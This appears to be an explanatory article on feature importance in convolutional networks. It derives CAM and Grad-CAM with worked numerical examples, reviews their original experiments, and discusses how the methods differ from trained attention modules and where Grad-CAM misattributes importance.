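# CAM and Grad-CAM compared with trained attention modules for feature importance in convolutional networks

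## What counts as a feature, and what makes one important?

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models used mostly to classify images, but also sound, spectra and sensor readings. They can have millions of trained weights, and a person reading those weights learns almost nothing about why the network classified one photograph as "husky" and another as "wolf". Researchers have therefore developed techniques that assign importance to parts of the input or parts of the network. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalisation Grad-CAM calculate an importance map from the network's activations after training. Attention modules, such as squeeze-and-excitation and CBAM (the convolutional block attention module), are extra layers that train together with the network and multiply its activations by learned weights, which many users also interpret as importance.

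Both techniques can produce a coloured heat map over the input, but the colours represent different quantities. Whether those quantities should agree depends on how one defines a feature and its importance.

### From an input to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. It then applies an activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero. This gives one activation for each position of the filter, and the grid of these activations is called a feature map, or channel. The filters of the next layer take all these maps as input and produce new ones. With a one-dimensional signal, the filter is a short row of weights that slides along time or wavelength,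 and the feature map is a row of activations.

In many networks the last feature maps go through global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean. Write $f_k(i,j)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $N$ for the number of positions. A final linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight $w_k^c$ that belongs to that channel and to class $c$, and adds the results to give the class score $S_c$:

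$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

*Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which applies CAM to brain recordings, uses this form. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and wrote the pooling step as a plain sum. The two versions differ by the constant factor $N$, which doesn't change any ranking. Zhou and colleagues also set the bias, the usual additive constant, to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. In one of their networks, the last layer has 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 positions, so pooling reduces about 200,000 activations to 1,024 means.

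Finally, softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(S_c)$ by its sum over all classes. The probability of "dome" can therefore rise just because the score for "palace" has fallen. CAM and Grad-CAM use the class score before softmax, so changes in the other classes' scores don't affect it.

The gradient of a class score contains one number for every input value or activation, which is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and all others stay fixed. In the equations above, raising $f_k(i,j)$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the mean $F_k$ by $\delta/N$ and the score by $w_k^c\,\delta/N$, so the gradient at that point is $w_k^c/N$. There is no such short formula deeper inside the network, so software applies the chain rule layer by layer, working backwards from the output. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the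 weights. Importance methods keep the weights fixed, and *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes how they take the gradient of one class output with respect to the image.

### Locations, channels and named variables

"Feature" has three meanings in this literature, and a ranking of features in one sense does not by itself give a ranking in another.

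A feature can be a location, such as a pixel, a patch of an image or a stretch of a recording. Heat maps can rank locations because a convolution preserves the layout of its input, so the top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image. The correspondence is coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, a 14 by 14 map has one cell for every 16 pixels of width, and each cell depends on a wider patch than that. This coarseness matters little because single pixels are poor units of explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that a pixel in isolation gives no relevant clue to a decision and that pixel-level explanations are vulnerable to noise.

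A feature can also be a channel. Zhou and colleagues expect each channel of the last layer to be active wherever some visual pattern occurs, but nobody chooses the pattern in advance. The input channels are red, green and blue, but Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues write that the meaning of the channels is lost in hidden layers. Knowing that channel 311 matters most is of little use until someone works out which pattern it detects.

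In the third use, a feature is a named input variable, as in statistics, such as the near-infrared band of a satellite image or the temperature sensor on a gearbox. An engineer deciding which sensor to leave out needs a ranking of these variables. Whether a heat map can provide one depends on how the variables enter the network. If the filter slides along the wavelength axis of a spectrum, each position in a feature map corresponds to a group of neighbouring bands, so the location nearly identifies the variable. If six sensors enter as parallel rows and the first filter sums across all six, later feature maps have a time axis but no sensor axis, so a heat map from the last layer can show which moment mattered but not which sensor.

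### Four meanings of importance

*Contribution* is the share of a class score that passes through a feature. In the pooled network above, channel $k$ contributes $w_k^c F_k$, and these shares add up to the score. A share is negative when the channel lowers the class score.

*Sensitivity* is the size of the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the feature changes slightly. In a linear model it is the coefficient, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye show in *Null importance* (2026) that if a smooth function does not depend on a feature, its gradient with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, but a zero gradient at one input does not imply that the function does not depend on the feature. For example, when the input to a ReLU is well below zero, a small change leaves the output at zero, but a large increase can make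 it positive.

*Loss on removal* is how much the class score or accuracy falls when a feature is removed. For a single input, one can set the feature to zero and record the fall in the class score. Over a dataset, one measures the fall in accuracy, which depends on whether the model is retrained. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) contrasts shuffling a variable's values in the test data with retraining the model without the variable. Shuffling measures how much the existing model relies on the variable, but it creates unrealistic inputs when variables are correlated. Retraining takes more computation and measures how much performance would fall if the variable were unavailable.

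*Assigned weight* is the number by which the network itself multiplies a feature while computing its answer. This is what an attention module produces.

The four meanings of importance can differ widely. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula that predicts a customer's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The customer holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second. The prediction is almost ten times as sensitive to the second investment, but the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second 10,000 (misprinted as 1,000 in the paper). The table adds a third investment, with a coefficient of 2, and the two remaining meanings of importance. The three investments are called savings, shares and a property fund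 here.

| Investment | Amount held | Contribution | Sensitivity | Loss on removal (typical error) | Assigned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 100,000 | 105,000 | 1.05 | 1,050 | 0.5 |
| Shares | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| Property fund | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 0.2 |

For the removal column, suppose that the formula is exactly right for all of a bank's customers and that the three holdings vary independently. If the bank doesn't know one of the holdings, its best guess is the average, and its typical error is the coefficient times the spread (the standard deviation) of that holding among customers. Spreads of 1,000, 500 and 10,000 dollars give the errors shown. Savings make up most of this customer's capital, but nearly every customer has about the same amount, so not knowing it adds little error.

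For the last column, suppose that the bank's program first multiplies the holdings by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and then, in a second step, by 2.1, 12.5 and 10. Each pair of weights multiplies to the original coefficient, so every forecast stays the same. Any other non-zero weights would give the same forecasts if the second step were adjusted to match. A real attention module computes new weights for each input, but those weights still leave out the size of the activation they multiply and what the later layers do with the product.

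The four columns give four different orders. No column is wrong.

Removal is harder to interpret when features depend on each other. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives the target $y = 5f_1 + 5f_2 + 2.5f_3$ plus noise, where $f_3$ is uncorrelated with the rest. When importance is measured by removing a feature and refitting the model, $f_1$ and $f_2$ score lower than $f_3$ despite their larger coefficients. Redundancy would explain this, since a refitted model can recover much of a missing variable from a similar one. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates marginal importance, the gain from using a variable alone instead of a constant guess, from conditional importance, the gain from adding it to all the others. A redundant variable can have high marginal importance and no conditional importance.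 A variable can also have conditional importance without marginal importance, as in an example from Raskutti and colleagues where the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. Neither flip alone carries any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it.

Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods are known to target the same notion of relevance. This complicates any comparison of Grad-CAM with attention weights, because the two can disagree without either being wrong.

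None of the four, when computed on a trained network, can establish what matters outside the model. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of an Alzheimer's disease classifier that reaches its best performance using only a few brain regions. The disease may well affect other regions that the model did not need.

### Reading a finished network or building the weights in

CAM and Grad-CAM are post-hoc attribution methods, which analyze a trained network without changing it or its predictions. An attention module is part of the network. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, explain its purpose in terms of average pooling, which weights every position in a feature map equally, including the background. A spatial attention module multiplies the activations by a map of weights before pooling, so that some positions count more than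 others. Removing a trained attention module generally changes the network's predictions, because the later layers were trained on its output.

Attention weights are not necessarily better explanations just because the network uses them in its computation. Mumuni and Mumuni give a general argument for built-in explanations, because post-hoc ones may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. They say that designing explanations in from the start improves on this, sometimes with lower accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, instead treat built-in interpretability as a claim that needs proof, and they name attention as a case where tests had already cast doubt on it. Their position is safer, because multiplying a channel by 0.9 is only one step of the computation, and the bank example shows how little one step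 can determine. Gomez and Mouchère add that designers built many convolutional attention modules to improve accuracy, not to explain predictions.

### One prediction or a whole dataset, faithful or plausible

Importance can be local, for one prediction, or global, over a whole dataset. A Grad-CAM map of one photograph is local. A statement that the near-infrared band matters most for telling crops apart is global, and it requires either a rule for combining many local results or a direct measurement on the dataset. Ancona and colleagues use these terms differently, calling sensitivity "local" and contribution "global" even when both concern a single input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) warns that the two usages are distinct.

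Any importance map can be judged on two separate qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell the example of a husky and wolf classifier that was deliberately trained on photographs in which wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. The classifier had good accuracy, but it labelled huskies on snow as wolves and wolves without snow as huskies. The importance map for a misclassified husky highlighted the snowy background, which looks absurd as an explanation of what makes a wolf. The map was still faithful, because the classifier relied on snow, and a more plausible map centred on the animal's face would have misrepresented how it made its decision.

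A test that rewards maps for covering the object in the picture therefore partly measures how good the network is. Gomez and Mouchère point out that a faithful map of a poor model would score lower. Asking people whether a map looks right has the same defect. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

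Researchers cannot measure a heat map's faithfulness directly, because they have no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely instead on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The usual proxy for heat maps is a masking test, which hides the parts that a map ranks highest and measures the fall in the class score. The result can depend on how much is hidden. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit in the order given by each of two methods. One method scored each pixel by the effect of removing it alone, and the other, Integrated Gradients, averaged the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The single-pixel ranking changed the score faster at first, but Integrated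 Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels, presumably because some pixels matter only as a group. Ancona and colleagues also proved that, for the methods they compared, the importance values match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot record how features act together, so Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or type of input, sets about as high a standard as a heat map can meet.

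## How do CAM and Grad-CAM compute an importance map?

CAM and Grad-CAM both take the feature maps of one convolutional layer, multiply each map by a single number for the class of interest, and add up the results. The sum is a small grid, which software enlarges and displays as a heat map. CAM takes the multipliers from the network's final linear layer, so it needs a network whose final layers have a particular structure, while Grad-CAM computes them from gradients and works with almost any convolutional network.

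### Dividing a class score among locations

With the bias $b_c$ included, the class score of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

The mean $F_k$ of each channel is a sum over positions divided by $N$. The order of the additions makes no difference, so the sum over positions can move to the front:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j).$$

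Zhou and colleagues named the grid $M_c$ the class activation map. Its average is the class score minus the bias. (Their version uses sum pooling and no bias, so the values add up to the score itself.) Location $(i,j)$ contributes exactly $M_c(i,j)/N$ to the score, and this contribution is negative where channels with negative weights dominate. These contributions are exact only for the cells of the feature map, not for the pixels underneath them.

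A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the last layer has two channels of 2 by 2 positions, that their weights for class A are 1 and 3, and that there is no bias:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The channel means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The map is

$$M_A = 1 \cdot f_1 + 3 \cdot f_2 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix},$$

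and its average is $10/4 = 2.5$, as it should be. The top-left cell has the strongest activation, but the bottom-right cell contributes more to the score (1.5 against 1) because its channel has three times the weight.

For a class B with weights 2 and −1, the same image has a score of 1.5 and the map

$$M_B = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern at the bottom right raises the score of A and lowers the score of B. The feature maps are the same for every class, and only the weights change. In Zhou and colleagues' photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

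### What CAM requires, and what it costs

Many image classifiers of the time had several fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the output. These layers combine activations from all positions, so there is no single weight per channel that CAM could use. To apply CAM to AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues replaced each network's final layers with a new convolutional layer, followed by global average pooling and a single linear layer. In GoogLeNet they also removed some of the later convolutional layers, which raised the map's resolution from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. They then fine-tuned each network on the 1.3 million training images of ILSVRC, an annual image recognition contest with 1,000 classes.

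The table gives their results, as percentages, on the contest's validation images. A top-1 error means the network's first answer was wrong, and a top-5 error means all of its first five answers were wrong.

| Network | Top-1 classification error, original | Top-1 classification error, modified | Top-5 localisation error with CAM, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 45.14 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 43.00 |
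| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 52.16 |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 49.53 |

Zhou and colleagues report that modifying a network for CAM usually lowers its accuracy by 1 to 2 points. That fits the top-5 classification errors, which rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. But top-1 errors rose by 2 to 3 points, and AlexNet's rose by 8.5 until they added two extra layers. The loss depends on the architecture. ResNet and several other later networks already end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so CAM works on them without modification or retraining.

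The last column of the table comes from the contest's localisation task, in which a program must name an object and draw a box around it. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks only on image labels, without boxes. To locate an object, they kept the part of each map above 20 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the test images, the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9 per cent. The error fell to 37.1 per cent when they instead drew one tight and one loose box for each of the two most probable classes and one loose box for the third.

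Zhou and colleagues compare CAM's 37.1 per cent error with the 34.2 per cent of an AlexNet trained on boxes. The gap is small partly because GoogLeNet is the better network. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes reached 26.7 per cent, and they acknowledge that CAM still had a long way to go when compared with a network of the same architecture.

The type of pooling also affected the maps. With max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation of each channel, GoogLeNet classified about as well as with average pooling (35.6 against 35.0 per cent top-1 error) but localised worse (45.26 against 43.00 per cent top-5 error). Zhou and colleagues explain that low activations anywhere on the object reduce the average, which encourages the network to respond to the whole object, whereas one highly distinctive part is enough to produce a high maximum.

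These experiments test whether the evidence the network uses lies on the object. They aren't needed to show that CAM divides the score correctly, because that follows from the algebra.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out to produce similar maps without changing or retraining the network. They estimate a weight for each channel from the gradient of the class score. The steps are:

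1. Run the network on the image, and keep the class score $S_c$ and the activations $f_k(i,j)$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Apply the chain rule backwards from $S_c$ to that layer. This gives a gradient $\partial S_c/\partial f_k(i,j)$ for every activation.
3. Average the gradients of each channel over all positions to get one weight per channel:
$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}.$$
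4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Apply a ReLU:
$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(i,j)\Big).$$
6. Enlarge $L_c$ to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

The class in step 1 is usually the one with the highest score, as XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Grad-CAM* notes, but any class will work, and so will outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the log probability of a caption that a network had written for a photograph, and for answers to questions about an image. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas hiding one patch of the image after another takes a new forward pass for every patch.

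If global average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant and the ReLU. The gradient in such a network is $w_k^c/N$ at every position of channel $k$, with or without a bias, so its average $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c/N$. Substituting into step 5 gives

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_c(i,j)\big).$$

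Grad-CAM is therefore the positive part of CAM divided by the number of positions, $N$. Both maps rank the locations with positive contributions in the same order, and the factor $1/N$ disappears when software rescales each map to its own maximum before colouring it. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the same relation, although in their conference version they write that $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ in the main text and keep the constant only in the appendix.

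In the two-channel example, the gradient of the score for class A is 1/4 at every position of channel 1 and 3/4 at every position of channel 2. The averages are the same numbers, so

$$L_A = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{3}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

These values equal the contributions of the two locations, and they add up to the score of 2.5. For class B, the values before the ReLU are 2 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 1.5. The ReLU removes the −0.5, so the map adds up to 2. When any location contributes negatively to a class's score, the Grad-CAM map no longer adds up to that score.

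In other architectures, the gradient can differ from one position to another within a channel. Averaging discards these differences and can put importance in the wrong place, as a later section explains. Selvaraju and colleagues call $\alpha_k^c$ a partial linearisation of the layers after the chosen one. In effect, Grad-CAM replaces those layers with a single linear layer whose weights can change from image to image, whereas CAM uses the same weights for every image.

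The weights $\alpha_k^c$ can also rank channels. Selvaraju and colleagues ranked the channels of a network that recognises types of places, and named each channel using a separate automatic procedure that identifies the visual concept it detects. For a photograph of a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights detected books and shelves, and those with the lowest detected sky, road, water and cars.

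Ranking channels by weight orders them by how sensitive the class score is to each one. A channel's contribution to the score is its weight times the sum of its activations. If a photograph contains no sky, the sky channel should be almost inactive, so it barely lowers the bookstore score even if its weight is strongly negative. In the example, channel 2 ranks first for class A on both measures, with a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 and a contribution of 1.5 against 1. If the single activation in channel 1 were 8 instead of 4, channel 1 would contribute 2 and rank first by contribution, but the weights would not change.

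### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because later layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers lose the spatial layout. When they applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 (the 16-layer version of VGGnet), the maps became steadily worse at locating a cat. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last group of layers, which share one resolution, located both a cat and a dog. Maps from earlier groups with a finer grid failed to find them.

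A map from an early layer is finer than the usual one, but it can also highlight unrelated objects. Early filters respond to edges and textures that occur all over an image, and a single weight per channel cannot separate the edges of a cat from those of a sofa.

The drawback of using the last convolutional layer is its low resolution, only 14 by 14 in VGG-16. In one photograph, the map missed the thin frames of some bicycles, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to this low resolution.

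### The score before or after softmax

Researchers still disagree about Grad-CAM's use of the score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, explain the practical reason for it. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ after softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial S_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i),$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i$ and $c$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. For a confident prediction, these values are all close to zero. At a probability of 0.9999, the derivative with respect to the class's own score is about 0.0001, so little of the gradient reaches the feature maps.

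The argument against using scores before softmax is that they contain a term that has no effect on the output. Adding the same amount $t$ to every class score multiplies every $\exp(S_i)$ by $\exp(t)$, which cancels in the division. If $t$ depends on the image, the probabilities still stay the same, but the gradients of the scores change because they now include the gradient of $t$.

The example shows how much this can matter. Imagine a second network that is identical to the first except that it adds four times the mean of channel 1 to the scores of both classes. The weights for class A become 5 and 3, and those for class B become 6 and −1. For the example image, the scores rise from 2.5 and 1.5 to 6.5 and 5.5. Both networks give the same probabilities for every possible image. But the class A map of the second network is

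$$M_A' = \begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix},$$

so the top-left location now comes first. CAM and Grad-CAM rank the two locations in opposite orders for two classifiers that nobody could tell apart by their outputs.

Lerma and Lucas point out that the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so two training runs could end in such a pair of networks. They don't measure how often this happens. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that such a pair can be created deliberately. After a classifier was altered in this way, Grad-CAM on the scores before softmax no longer located the soccer ball in a photograph, although the probabilities had not changed.

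Using the probability instead of the score removes this ambiguity, but the map then means something different. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between ordinary Grad-CAM maps:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k),$$

where $E_k$ is the map for the score of class $k$ before the ReLU. In the example, the probabilities of A and B are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the map for the probability of A is

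$$0.73 \times 0.27 \times \left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.20&0\\0&0.39\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ReLU removes the top-left location because that location raises the score of B more than the score of A, which makes A less probable. The second network produces the same map because the added term cancels in the subtraction. A map computed from probabilities therefore shows what favoured a class over its competitors, whereas one computed from scores shows what raised the class's own score.

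Probabilities, which compare a class with its competitors, are arguably the better measure for telling a wolf from a husky. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but concede that Grad-CAM may do better with scores because the gradients of probabilities can vanish. They also found public Grad-CAM code that uses probabilities, so a published map doesn't always follow the original definition, which uses scores.

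### Why negative values disappear

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only locations that support the class. They expected negative values to belong mostly to other objects in the image. In a test on ILSVRC, the top-1 localisation error was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it.

That result justifies using the ReLU to draw boxes, but it is a weaker reason for using the ReLU to measure importance. A location that lowers the class score also helps explain that score, and the usual map doesn't distinguish it from a location with no effect. Reversing the sign of the gradients reveals the locations that lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting map a counterfactual explanation, since removing what it highlights should make the network more confident in the class. For class B in the example, the reversed map has 0.5 at the bottom right and zero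 elsewhere.

The other variants also show the limits of localisation as a test. Taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error to 58.19 per cent, slightly below that of the standard method. Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt it because the maps looked somewhat worse and most ImageNet images, on which the contest is based, contain only one class. A method can draw a good box in an image with one object without telling classes apart.

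### What Guided Grad-CAM adds

An enlarged 14 by 14 map can show that a cat mattered but not which details of the cat did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that computes a gradient for every pixel. At each ReLU in the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation sets the gradient to zero if it is negative or if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation alone produces sharp pictures, but those for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph are almost identical.

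Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation image. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog next to it. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret these features as the reason the network chose that class.

The calculation does not fully support this reading. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class, so almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. The stripes appear because they are prominent details in a region that supports "tiger cat". They would appear just as sharply if the classification had depended on the shape of the cat's head.

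### The original tests of Grad-CAM

Much of Grad-CAM's early reputation comes from the experiments Selvaraju and colleagues ran to test it. They first repeated the ILSVRC localisation task with an unmodified VGG-16, drawing a box around the largest region where a map's values exceeded 15 per cent of its maximum. The table compares Grad-CAM's errors, in per cent, with those of CAM, plain pixel gradients and c-MWP, which traces a class back through the network with winner-take-all probabilities.

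| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM (modified network) | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error was 0.7 points lower than CAM's, but its top-5 error was higher. A box counts only if the class is right, which gave Grad-CAM an advantage because the unmodified network misclassified about 3 per cent fewer images. The results therefore show that Grad-CAM can produce maps as useful as CAM's without any loss of classification accuracy, but they don't suggest that its maps locate objects better.

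For GoogLeNet, which already has the ending that CAM requires, CAM and Grad-CAM have the same two errors, 60.09 and 49.34 per cent. The proof implies this match, but the match may not be independent confirmation, because Zhou and colleagues had already reported the same numbers for the original GoogLeNet with a threshold of 20 per cent. A different threshold would normally change at least a few boxes, so the later paper may have reused the earlier result.

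Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid online workers to examine what people could learn from the maps. In the first, 43 workers saw visualisations for photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which one each visualisation depicted. The study used 90 image-category pairs, with nine ratings for each visualisation. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map raised the workers' accuracy from 44.44 to 61.23 per cent for Guided Backpropagation (the combination is called Guided Grad-CAM) and from 53.33 to 60.37 per cent for Deconvolution, another pixel-level method. Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class, but 61 per cent is a modest result because guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

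In the second study, 54 workers compared a visualisation from VGG-16 with one from AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 was more accurate (a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20), but the study used only images that both networks had classified correctly. The average rating in favour of VGG-16 was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so most of the effect was present without Grad-CAM. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, a user's ability to pick the better model is not evidence of faithfulness. Both studies also used the sharpened, guided pictures, so they provide little evidence about the plain heat maps that most people now call Grad-CAM.

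Selvaraju and colleagues used the plain maps to diagnose gender bias in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. The network was trained on 250 images of each from a search engine and reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the size of each class the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent and the maps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes. The rise in accuracy after this change to the training data is better evidence that the network had relied on gender than the appearance of the maps alone.

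Selvaraju and colleagues also made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog, although the probability of that class had fallen to about $10^{-20}$. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. It also shows that a clear map for a class doesn't mean the network gives that class a high probability. Rescaling gives every map the same maximum, so the colours show where the evidence for a class is, but not how strong it is.

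In the most direct test of faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the results of occlusion, which hides one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the class score. They computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put all locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects.

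| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but the differences are small and reported without margins of error, and even the highest correlation is low. The gap between Grad-CAM and CAM probably comes from the use of different networks, because CAM needed a modified and retrained VGG-16. In the same network, the two maps differ only by the ReLU and a constant.

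Occlusion is also an imperfect reference. Selvaraju and colleagues tried masks from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels for their illustrations and preferred 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Hiding a patch can also have little effect if another part of the image contains the same evidence. A low correlation may therefore reflect faults in the Grad-CAM map, the occlusion map or both.

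The maps matched the effects of hiding parts of the image much more closely for a network that answers questions about images, with a correlation of 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. For the same network, Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with records of where people looked to answer 1,374 questions, and found a much weaker correlation of 0.136.

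## When does Grad-CAM mark regions that did not support the prediction?

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it treats the channel's pattern as equally important wherever it occurs in the image. This is correct for the last feature maps of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. In other networks, the layers after the layer used for Grad-CAM can treat the same pattern differently at different positions. Grad-CAM may then mark a location that had no effect on the class score or lowered it.

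### What averaging the gradients removes

Some networks don't pool their last feature maps to one number each, but give every position of every channel its own weight in the next layer. Such a network could learn that a patch of blue supports "airliner" at the top of a photograph, where it is probably sky, and counts against it at the bottom, where it is probably water. Suppose that one channel detects blue, that a single linear layer without a bias computes the score, and that the activations and gradients are

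$$f = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. The top-left cell adds 6 to it and the lower-right cell subtracts 1.

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, which gives a weight of $(2 + 0 + 0 - 1)/4 = 0.25$, and multiplies the whole channel by it:

$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

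The lower-right cell now appears to support the class a third as strongly as the top-left cell, although removing the lower-right cell would raise the score from 5 to 6. The ReLU can't correct this because the map contains no negative values.

Grad-CAM can also miss a region that did support the prediction. If the lower-right gradient were −3 instead of −1, the score would be 3 and the average gradient −0.25. Both cells would then be negative and the ReLU would leave a blank map, even though the top-left cell still adds 6 to the score.

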